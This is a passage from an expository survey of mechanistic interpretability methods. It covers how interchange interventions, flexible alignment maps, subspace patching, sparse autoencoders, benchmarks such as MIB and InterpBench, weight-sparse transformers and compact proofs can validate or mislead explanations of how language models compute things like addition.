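Another experiment would replace the combined output of the adding neurons with the exact points on the circles for a + b, discarding everything else they write. If the model still added just as well, the separate rules would matter only because they produce those points. In a related experiment on GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of its 4,587 most important neurons with fitted waves and kept roughly 75% of the performance. But the formula for each neuron had 27 adjustable numbers and could include waves in a, b and a + b. It could fit a neuron that followed one of Nikankin and colleagues' remainder rules as easily as one that followed the clock, so the result doesn't favour the clock.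 A fairer comparison would give each account the same number of adjustable parameters and score it on sums not used to fit it.

Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model for both experiments because its weights are public and researchers have already found many of the neurons involved.

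## Random networks that pass the tests: when a feature description fits too easily

A feature-level account names variables, such as the state in the Dallas prompt, and claims that the network computes its answer from them. Researchers mainly test such an account by copying one variable's value from another input and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. Swapping Texas for California was a test of this kind. But researchers have to choose which aspects of the activations count as the variable, and with enough freedom in that choice, even a network with random weights can pass.

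### Swapping one variable at a time

Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which an algorithm predicts the result of every patch. Geiger and colleagues tested the idea on a task in which a network receives four items and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has two variables. L is true if the first two items match, R is true if the last two match, and the answer is "yes" if L and R have the same value.

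| Run | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input: A A B C | true | false | no |
| Source input: D E F F | false | true | no |
| Base, with L from the source | false | false | yes |
| Base, with R from the source | true | true | yes |
| Base, with both from the source | false | true | no |

Both inputs give "no", but copying either variable alone should give "yes". A network that does this seems to store the two variables separately and combine them as the algorithm does.

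The test can also distinguish between variables. Suppose the source is D D F G, whose first pair also matches, so copying L should change nothing. If the patched activations held the first item instead of L, the patch would turn the base into D A B C and change the answer to "yes".

L will rarely have a neuron to itself. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, φ, which is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations h as a new list of numbers with a block for each variable:

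φ(h) = (z_L, z_R, z_rest)

To swap L, they take z_L from the source and the other blocks from the base, apply φ in reverse, and run the rest of the network on the resulting activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under φ if the network's answer matches the algorithm's for every base, source and choice of variables to swap. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in a test set for which the answers match.

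An earlier, stricter definition by Beckers and Halpern (2019) gave each variable its own group of neurons, so φ could not mix them. Some such requirement is necessary because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions doesn't show where a network represents each variable.

Researchers often find φ with distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues. It adjusts φ by gradient descent until the swaps give the answers that the algorithm predicts. If φ also works on swaps it wasn't trained on, researchers count that as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

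### A map for any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves it. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can;
- different inputs give different activations in every layer;
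- in every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible answer;
- the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order;
- the network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps different inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding.

The proof relies on swaps creating combinations that no single input produces. After a swap, z_L comes from one input and the rest from another, and φ can assign this combination to any unused activation. Infinitely many activations make the network output "yes", and infinitely many make it output "no". So φ can send each combination to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires, which in effect makes φ a table of the algorithm's answers that the network only reads out.

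A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. For the task with two pairs, they used a network with three layers of 16 neurons. When φ was itself a neural network with ten layers, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. When φ was restricted to rotations, which turn the coordinate axes without bending them, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer. On its own, that drop might suggest that the network no longer stores L and R separately there. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

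They then used the Mary-and-John task with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("Juana and Kristi … Juana gave it to") or ABBA ("Juana and Kristi … Kristi gave it to"). It outputs the second name for ABAB and the first name for ABBA. They trained each map on a million swaps in the model's middle layer.

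With a complex enough map, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100%. Even at the end of training, the algorithm could be fitted, though less accurately, to the two smallest models, which never learn the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task because, without a swap, φ and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its own answer. The score covers only runs with swaps, so the map can supply answers that the model could not.

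The map was probably learning to do the task itself, judging by how its error fell during training. On the randomly initialised 31-million-parameter model, the error stayed level between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, much as the error of small transformers does when they grok modular addition.

### What the map may do

This result looks like an argument against feature-level accounts, but it also shows that how much they claim depends on how φ is restricted. If φ can be anything, saying that a network uses L rules out almost nothing, so an account has to be more specific, for example by saying that the network stores L along one direction, from which later layers read it. That rules out a great deal. A rotation came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, so passing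 the test with a rotation is evidence of something that training produced.

The claim about encoding then needs its own support. A researcher who allows only rotations has assumed that networks store variables along straight lines or in flat subspaces, so a good score can't fully establish that assumption. A bad score may mean only that the network uses another encoding, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks do, including recurrent networks that store sequences. They find it natural to read the rotation results as support for the simpler encoding, but say they cannot justify this formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even rotations may partly learn the task.

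The same problem came up earlier with probes. A complex probe can memorise the answers instead of revealing what a network encodes, and researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the swaps can support a feature description. Merullo and colleagues read the direction of the position signal from the weights of GPT-2 small before testing it, and Nanda and colleagues found their ten directions in the matrix that produces the logits. Both groups therefore had a reason to expect later parts of the network to respond to those directions. Distributed alignment search provides no such reason, because it picks whichever directions make the swaps produce the right answers.

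Another check is to test the map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In their main experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the map on different sentences, but the same names could appear in both sets. When they used separate names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map that worked for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, a complex map was still perfect and a rotation did reasonably well.

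This is the most useful result in the paper for judging explanations, because it suggests treating φ as part of the explanation. The algorithm and map for the random model yield correct answers to what-if questions only about familiar names, while those for the trained model also work for new names. We can therefore see that the trained model's explanation is better without first deciding how complex a map may be. But a simpler map isn't always better, since the complex map generalised better than the rotation.

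There is some direct evidence for restricting the map as well. In another task, P, Q and R each record whether a pair of items matches, and two algorithms give the same answers:

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

Q and (P or R)

Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, each to use a different algorithm. With a rotation, the algorithm a network had been trained to use scored perfectly in the second layer, while the algorithm it had not been trained to use scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With complex maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% in both networks. These results favour rotations, but the researchers had trained the networks to store each variable in its own group of neurons, which suits rotations perfectly. A network that learns from ordinary data might not separate its variables this way.

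### A patch that works through an inactive pathway

Even a single straight direction can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. The network's output always equals its input x:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero, although it would affect the output if it had another value. To patch along a direction v of length 1, we measure how far the source and base activations extend along v, and add the difference to the base:

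patched = base + (p_source − p_base)·v

Suppose x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, and v points equally along h₁ and h₂. The patch adds 2 to each of those units, changing (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had copied x from the source. Yet v doesn't include h₃. The patch takes the difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and adds part of it to h₂, which the network never activates on its own.

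Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They used distributed alignment search to look for the position signal in the MLP block of layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this block contributes very little to the task, but patching one direction in its neurons removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Replacing the activations of the entire block strengthened the preference by 8%. The direction's effect is suspicious because it is much larger than the effect of the whole block that contains it.

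The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Activations may still differ between prompts along any of these dimensions.

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that a patch isn't wrong just because it involves dimensions that later layers ignore, since a network's real encoding of a feature may lie partly in those dimensions (recounted in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The three-unit network supports this point. When x changes, the activations move equally along h₁ and h₃. Patching along that direction changes (1, 0, 1) into (5, 0, 5), the activation that x = 5 normally produces. Nobody would call this patch an illusion, even though half of the change is in h₁.

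We can separate the two cases by removing the part of the direction that the output ignores. In the legitimate patch, h₃ remains and the output is still 5. In the illusory one, only h₂ remains, which is zero in both runs, so the patch changes nothing. When Makelov and colleagues did this to the direction in the MLP block, its effect dropped from 46.7% to 13.5%. The effect of the direction they had found in the residual stream after layer 8 dropped only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.) The same search method therefore found a real signal in the residual stream and mostly an artefact in the MLP block.

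Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in the toy network the distinction depends on the choice of axes, because rotating the hidden layer can put the illusory direction in the place of h₃. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP block's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. One could also argue that the MLP block contains two copies of the signal that normally cancel each other, and that the patch changes only one of them. The researchers think this is unlikely because nearly every MLP block between two communicating parts would need to contain such a pair.

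### A carry digit in Llama

Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a more general version of the problem, in which both directions can be active. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other steers the output. A map can join the two into what they call a parasite feature, even if the model never uses the first to control the second.

In their clearest example, they hypothesised a deliberately absurd algorithm that continues "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". In English, the subject's gender doesn't determine whether a verb is singular or plural. They looked for the algorithm in Pythia 1B, and found that swapping the subject's gender in rotated coordinates had some effect on the verb. Swapping it with a slightly more flexible map, which could also stretch and skew two of those coordinates, let them control the verb strongly.

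Addition is the more worrying example. Llama 3.1 8B completes "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with 91. If the model stores whether to carry a 1, copying that variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Earlier researchers had considered this variable plausible but could not find it with rotations. The more flexible map found it, so a researcher who looked only at swap accuracy might have concluded that the model carries digits.

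Sutter, Yao and colleagues then found that one diagonal of the two coordinates separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving along the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer by 10. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the inputs lay in the regions that produced their own answers, as they should if the model uses the variable. Ablating the two carry coordinates reduced the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The researchers could also link the same carry information to changes other than 10, which makes no sense for a carry digit.

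This fits the signs from GPT-J and Claude 3.5 Haiku that language models don't add by carrying, but it doesn't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in Llama. Other parts of the model might also compensate for the ablation. And the definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, which the researchers define partly informally. Carrying and the tens digit are related in arithmetic, unlike gender and verb number, which are plainly unrelated, so for addition the case for a parasite feature depends on the geometry and the ablation.

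The researchers proved that a linear map can join any two such directions if the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that a rotation can too under stricter conditions. Restricting the map therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Several descriptions of one network

A network may also have more than one description that passes every test. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed this in toy networks. Sun and Toneva summarise the result as a many-to-many relationship, in which one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. The problem arises whether researchers find the circuit before the algorithm or start from a list of algorithms. Programs also extract many subgraphs from GPT-2 and Pythia, which raises the same problem in larger models.

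Some of this is harmless. For the task with two pairs, an algorithm that has only the variable L, and works out everything else in one step, fits any network that the algorithm with L and R fits, because it is just a less detailed description. The two algorithms with P, Q and R do conflict, because they lead to different predictions about what a swap will do.

Joshi and colleagues compare this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, an experiment can narrow the possible explanations only to those that the available interventions can't separate. If sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's prompts, the researcher can't tell from those prompts which of the two a feature represents. This suggests looking for an intervention for which the remaining explanations predict different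 results, instead of collecting more swaps of the kind they all predict correctly.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar difficulty because they find features without being told what to look for. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that, without further assumptions, no such method can be guaranteed to recover the variables that produced the data. Hu and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues (2025) found that a sparse autoencoder's features are not a unique way to divide up a model's activity. Hu and colleagues also describe a more encouraging later result by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the subspaces features occupy can be reproduced across autoencoders trained separately on the same model, even though the individual features may differ.

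If that holds generally, researchers should trust the subspace more than the list of features within it. In Haiku, for example, predictions about the character-count curve and the heads that rotate it should still hold with a different crosscoder, while predictions about a feature labelled "35–55" might not.

### Prominent features and important ones

Researchers often look for features by finding the directions that account for most of the variation in a network's activations. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that the amount of variation a feature explains is a poor guide to its importance. They describe a small network trained to output two independent properties of its input, one easy to compute (a linear function of the input) and the other hard (a highly nonlinear one). It learned both perfectly. In the last layer before the output, the easy property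 explained over 50% of the variation in the activations, and the hard one only about 5%.

The two properties had the same role, since each determined one of the network's two answers. But in a plot of the directions with the most variation, the inputs clustered clearly by the easy property and showed hardly any sign of the hard one. Even the neurons that carried information about the hard property usually responded more to the easy one.

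This is partly because networks tend to learn easy properties first, and what they learn first takes up more of the activations. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap. Hard properties can also be computed in several ways, which spreads them over more directions.

This makes comparisons between networks unreliable. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property, and very different from one trained only on the hard property. Networks trained on the same hard property did not look especially similar to each other. Sun and Toneva's test compares activations linearly, so two models that use the same algorithm might still get a low score because they encode a hard feature differently.

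Sparse autoencoders are probably affected too, because they are trained to reproduce as much of the activations as possible. A feature that explains 5% of the variation could be essential to an answer and still be among the last an autoencoder learns. Interchange interventions avoid this bias because they measure the effect on the answer, but a researcher must think of the hard variable before swapping it.

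Lampinen and colleagues also discuss an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted. The calculation is correct, but the patterns in the encrypted data have no obvious relation to it. Nobody expects a language model to work this way, but the example shows that failing to find a variable with simple maps is weak evidence that a system doesn't compute it.

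### Random networks as a baseline

It therefore makes sense to run the same analysis on a random network and see how much of the result remains, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps. Scoring above chance is not enough, because interchange interventions on random models sometimes do so even with simple maps. Researchers can also train the map on an arbitrary variable that the network's task does not require. If the map scores equally well on that variable, the score reflects the map's flexibility.

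Heap and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to sparse autoencoders by training them on transformers with random weights. Researchers often judge whether an autoencoder's features are meaningful by having a language model describe each feature and scoring how well the description predicts which new texts activate it. Joshi and colleagues cite the study as showing that these scores can be high even when the structure is random.

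A random transformer still gives different words different activations, so an autoencoder can presumably find a feature that is active on the word "Dallas". Anyone could describe that feature correctly, but the description would be no evidence of what the network had learned. Yona and Greenfeld made a similar point about saliency maps.

A good score on a random network shows that a label based only on the texts that activate a feature needs further evidence, such as a correct prediction about an intervention. A random transformer might well have a feature for "Dallas", but activating its feature for "California" would not make it answer "Sacramento", unless researchers had trained a map to produce that answer. The score doesn't prove that the same features are meaningless in a trained network.

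## Networks with known answers, and tests by usefulness

Running a method on a random network shows how well it can score when there is nothing to find. Researchers can test a method on networks whose mechanism they know because they built it in. They can also judge an explanation without an intervention score, by what it lets them prove about a network, whether it helps with a practical task, or how well it meets the standards that philosophers apply to scientific theories.

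### Programs turned into transformers

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLP blocks can do. Whoever wrote the program knows which part of the network computes each variable, and can check whether an interpretability method finds it. A researcher can also replace part of a trained network with a compiled part. If the network still works, that is good evidence that she has understood what the original part does.

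Compiled networks are tidier than trained ones. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions and adds nothing the program doesn't need, whereas a trained model packs many features into the same dimensions. GPT-2 small also has heads that lower the right answer's score and heads that take over when others are missing. A method could do well on compiled networks only because they lack these complications. *Tracr* acknowledges that its networks are unrealistic and calls it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

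*InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits, most of them taken from *Tracr* programs. Because the weights come from training, they look more natural than the ones *Tracr* compiles. On these networks, ACDC was substantially better at finding the true circuit than an older method that trains masks. ACDC's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which is much faster.

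Each of these networks still runs only one algorithm. *InterpBench* therefore treats passing its benchmark as a minimum requirement, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in these networks won't be faithful on a large language model. That seems reasonable, but a method that passes may still fail on a model with thousands of overlapping mechanisms.

### A common benchmark

Researchers don't know the true circuit in ordinary models, so they have to rely on faithfulness. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing how they ablate the rest of the network can even reverse the ranking of two methods. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore fixed the tasks, the donor inputs and the scoring so that results would be comparable. The tasks are the Mary-and-John sentences,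 arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

They define a circuit's faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. To avoid depending on one circuit size, they measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and estimate

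CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

where Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges. A score of 0 is best. A circuit that leaves out GPT-2 small's negative name movers might do the task better than the model does, with f above 1, and CMD counts this excess as an error. This makes it a better measure for explanations than a second score in the benchmark, the plain area under f, which rewards the excess.

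Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall in the 2025 results. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 on arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.22 on the harder science questions, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one network with a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task, which let them measure the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside it. These probabilities do not match the faithfulness scores very well. Patching every edge in turn had the best CMD on GPT-2 small, 0.02, but a probability of only 0.28 on the known circuit, lower than the 0.44 for random rankings. Edge attribution patching with average values did poorly on GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.29, but its probability on the known circuit was 0.78. The known circuit comes from a single small network, and Mueller and colleagues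 ran the slow edge-by-edge method on fewer examples. Still, the results suggest that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without consisting of the edges that normally produce it.

*MIB* has a separate set of tests for features, in which a method must find where a model stores a given variable. For multiple-choice questions, one variable is the position of the right answer in the list and another is its letter. In an invented example, the base question has options A to D, and the source question has options W to Z with the second one correct. If a researcher copies the position from the source, the model should answer B, but if she copies the letter, it should answer X. Distributed alignment search separated the two variables in many layers and generally did best in these tests. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

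These scores are weaker evidence that an explanation is true than scores on a known circuit, because nobody knows whether the model uses the variable. For addition, Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that language models carry a 1, and they reward methods for finding the carry digit in Llama 3.1 8B. But later work on the same model suggested that a carry digit found by flexible maps was an artefact. If Llama doesn't carry, the method that explains it best would score low on this test.

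### Networks trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead let training choose the mechanism but forced the models to use very few connections. They trained the models to predict Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that still did the task when they held everything outside the circuit at its average value.

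The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. Ablating a circuit alone severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed a test for necessity as well as sufficiency.

A Python string must close with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that chooses the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node can be as small as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. In the first layer, one neuron is active on both kinds of opening quote, and another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which quote the model writes.

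The circuit for closing lists led to better tests. The model has to write "]" after a flat list and "]]" after a nested one. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on how much text there is:

depth signal ≈ open brackets / tokens so far

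In an invented example, the signal is 0.2 with two open brackets in 10 tokens and 0.05 with two in 40 tokens, which is lower than for a flat list of 10 tokens. Because the signal weakens as the list gets longer, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with a single bracket, and it did, even without pruning. They also made it write "]]" after a flat list by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment earlier in the code.

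Knowing only which heads matter would not have suggested either failure. The researchers had to know what the signal stood for and that the head averaged it. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models average too, although long lists could cause errors for other reasons.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues have trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose three circuits to examine closely because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The parts they interpreted in the list circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they doubt that anyone could have traced that circuit without examples of the task.

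They don't expect sparse models to replace ordinary ones. As a first step towards explaining existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps that translate activations between the two. Changing the quote signal in the sparse model and translating the change into the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quote where a double one belonged. A similar edit for the colon after "while True" had a weaker effect.

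A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not the case in ordinary models.

### Explanations as short proofs

An intervention experiment covers only the prompts that researchers try, while a proof can cover every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggested judging an explanation by how much it shortens a proof that the network is accurate. (The bound that Yip and colleagues proved for modular addition belongs to the same line of work.)

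Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP block, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so 12 gets roughly twelve times as much attention as 10.

A computer can prove that a network is accurate without this explanation, by running all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof has to skip some inputs, and the explanation gives reasons why skipping them is safe. For example, the head's output is a weighted mixture of what it copies from each position. Gross and colleagues used this to prove that if a network is right on the related inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on an input with four. Attention also depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number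 in the list, so a still shorter proof can treat all the much smaller numbers as a group and assume the worst about them.

| Proof | What it uses | Computing steps | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing about the mechanism | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | how the head mixes its inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | also how attention depends on size | about 2 million | 70.2% |

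The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks, all of which are actually about 99.9% accurate. Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees, so neither column alone is a fair measure. Brute force gives the exact accuracy without any understanding, and a proof that accuracy is at least 0% is trivial. A better explanation gives a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length, or the same guarantee from a shorter proof.

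Unlike ordinary ablation, a proof has to assume that the parts an explanation leaves out take the worst possible values, so a claim that some part "hardly matters" must hold even in that case. The results fit the idea that accurate explanations are useful. Some of the proofs treat the table of attention scores as the product of a single pattern, and they gave stronger guarantees for networks where this was closer to true.

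But a true explanation can still yield a useless bound. In these networks, the main pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest changes very little. The scores come from multiplying several matrices, and simplifying each matrix separately would shorten the proof. Each error is small, but if we assume that the errors reinforce each other as much as possible at every step, the total becomes orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the bound no longer guarantees anything useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel out. This would be a serious obstacle in models with dozens of layers, for which nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees.

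We can also use a bound to answer only one kind of what-if question: whether the network would be right on other inputs. We can't use it directly to predict what would happen if someone patched the attention head. The bound is linked to explanation because its proof is short, and the only known ways to skip checking most inputs depend on facts about how the network works.

### Circuits with guarantees

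In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for a circuit whose output provably stays within a chosen distance δ of the full network's for every input in a region, such as every picture whose pixels differ only slightly from a given one. To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use existing verification software to bound the difference between the two outputs. They can similarly require the circuit to keep working when activations outside it are set to any values they could take in that region, instead of only to zeros or averages.

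In experiments on image classifiers, standard circuits that matched the network on sampled inputs could stop matching after tiny changes to those inputs. Anani and colleagues' *Certified Circuits* method guards against a different problem, which is that the circuit might change depending on the examples used to find it.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "smallest circuit", using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It adds the outputs of six parts and keeps only whether the total is odd or even:

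v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

Here ⊕ means "1 if exactly one of the two is 1". The whole network outputs x₂, because the other parts cancel in pairs. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} also outputs x₂, and removing any one part breaks it. Many programs that search for circuits would stop there, although v₁ alone outputs x₂. The circuit {v₂, v₄} outputs x₂ as well, and we can't shrink it even by removing several parts at once. Yet it doesn't include v₁, and it computes x₂ less directly.

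Proving that a circuit is minimal therefore doesn't prove that it is the only one. The guarantees also concern only outputs, so they make a circuit more trustworthy but don't show what its parts represent.

### Tests by usefulness

Many researchers want interpretability to help people detect or change what a model does. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler ways to make two Gemma 2 models write about a given concept and to detect the concept in a text. Prompting worked best for getting the models to write about the concept. One of the best detection methods was to take the average activation on texts with the concept, subtract the average on texts without it, and measure how far a new text's activations extend in the direction of that difference. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

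Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the model's activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request that were not in its training data. Probes that used a few autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on new kinds, so the autoencoder had apparently lost some of the relevant information. After these results, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

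The *MIB* results agree, but in all three comparisons the researchers had chosen the concept beforehand, and the winning method had usually learned to find it from labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find features that nobody has thought of, as a related method did for Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks. The lost information is harder to excuse, because a list of features that omits something the model represents will lead to wrong answers to some what-if questions.

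Since then, practical tests have become more common. In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish two research orientations: "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at safety interventions and measures progress on proxy tasks, and "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete understanding. Seth and colleagues released a toolkit that lets researchers judge a circuit by how well it guides pruning, editing or further training of the model. Such tests are useful because researchers can compare a new method with a simple one, such as a prompt or a linear probe, and are less likely to be persuaded by a plausible story when the simple method works better.

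But controlling a model and explaining it are different aims. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a prompt can control a model without revealing anything about its parts. An explanation can also be thorough without having a practical use. The account of how a transformer adds modulo 113 is among the most complete explanations of any network, although nobody needs a transformer for that task. Prompting steers a model better than a feature does, but that is no evidence against a description of the feature.

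A failed prediction is evidence against an explanation. If activating the "Texas" features didn't make the model treat the state as Texas, their label would be wrong, however well prompting works. The most relevant practical tests of explanations are therefore those that people can pass only with the deeper description. Gao and colleagues' list circuit is a good example, because someone who knew that the model averaged its brackets would know not to trust it with long lists.

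### Simplicity and other virtues

Two explanations can pass the same tests and contradict each other. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research groups that analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms, both of which looked valid. To choose between such explanations, the paper collects what philosophers of science call explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

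One of these is simplicity, which people can measure in several ways. One way is to count the entities in an explanation, and sparse autoencoders do something like this by keeping the number of active features low. But this favours ever larger collections of very specific features. Counting bits instead penalises larger collections, because it takes about 10 bits to say which of 1,000 features is active and about 20 bits for a million. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that counting bits discourages unwanted feature splitting and gives researchers a principled way to choose the number of features.

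Unification is the ability to connect observations that would otherwise be separate. They base it on a quantity they call co-explanation:

co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · … · P(xₙ | E)) ]

where P(x | E) is the probability of observation x if explanation E is correct. Suppose there is an even chance that a damaged model has lost a certain head. If two tasks both depend entirely on that head, each will work with probability ½, but both will work with probability ½ rather than ¼. The ratio is 2, so the explanation gets credit for linking the tasks. If each task depended on a different head, and the two heads failed independently, the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0. Circuits do badly on this virtue, because researchers usually find one for each task and seldom ask which parts the tasks share.

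A good explanation should also be fruitful, meaning it predicts things its authors didn't know when they proposed it, and hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by the goddess Demeter's sadness while her daughter was in the underworld, and one could replace any of the characters without changing the predictions. The modern explanation is harder to vary because changing the tilt of the Earth's axis would make it get the seasons wrong.

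Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply their list of virtues to the most literal explanation of a network's output, a record of every calculation the network made to produce it. The record is causal, precise, accurate, consistent and falsifiable. But it is as complicated as the network, treats every input separately, appeals to no general principles and predicts nothing new. It is also easy to vary, since a small change to one weight usually makes no difference to performance. They conclude that the record is a valid explanation but not a good one, mainly because it isn't simple.

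This case shows a problem with judging explanations by how many what-if questions they answer. A record of one run covers only one input, but anyone with the whole network can record a run on any input, after any intervention. By that count, a copy of the network would explain the network better than any account of its features or circuits. The count is therefore useful only when comparing accounts that a person could work through, or when combined with a measure of length, as in the table of proofs.

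Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly partly because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. Simplicity alone can mislead. Carrying digits is a simpler and more unified account of addition than a bag of heuristics, but the evidence from GPT-J and Claude 3.5 Haiku is against it. Virtues such as simplicity and unity can help us choose only between explanations that fit the evidence about equally well.

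## Chips, brains, programs and weather: where the comparisons fail

Arguments about whether anyone can explain a neural network often rely on a comparison with something more familiar. Sceptics can point to a computer chip that neuroscience methods failed to explain, or to a worm whose nervous system biologists mapped 40 years ago and still can't simulate. Optimists compare a network to a compiled program, which engineers can take apart and read. These comparisons are all partly right, but some conclusions people draw from them depend on properties that networks don't have.

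### A chip that plays Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood completely. It was the processor in the Apple I and other early home computers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every wire while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

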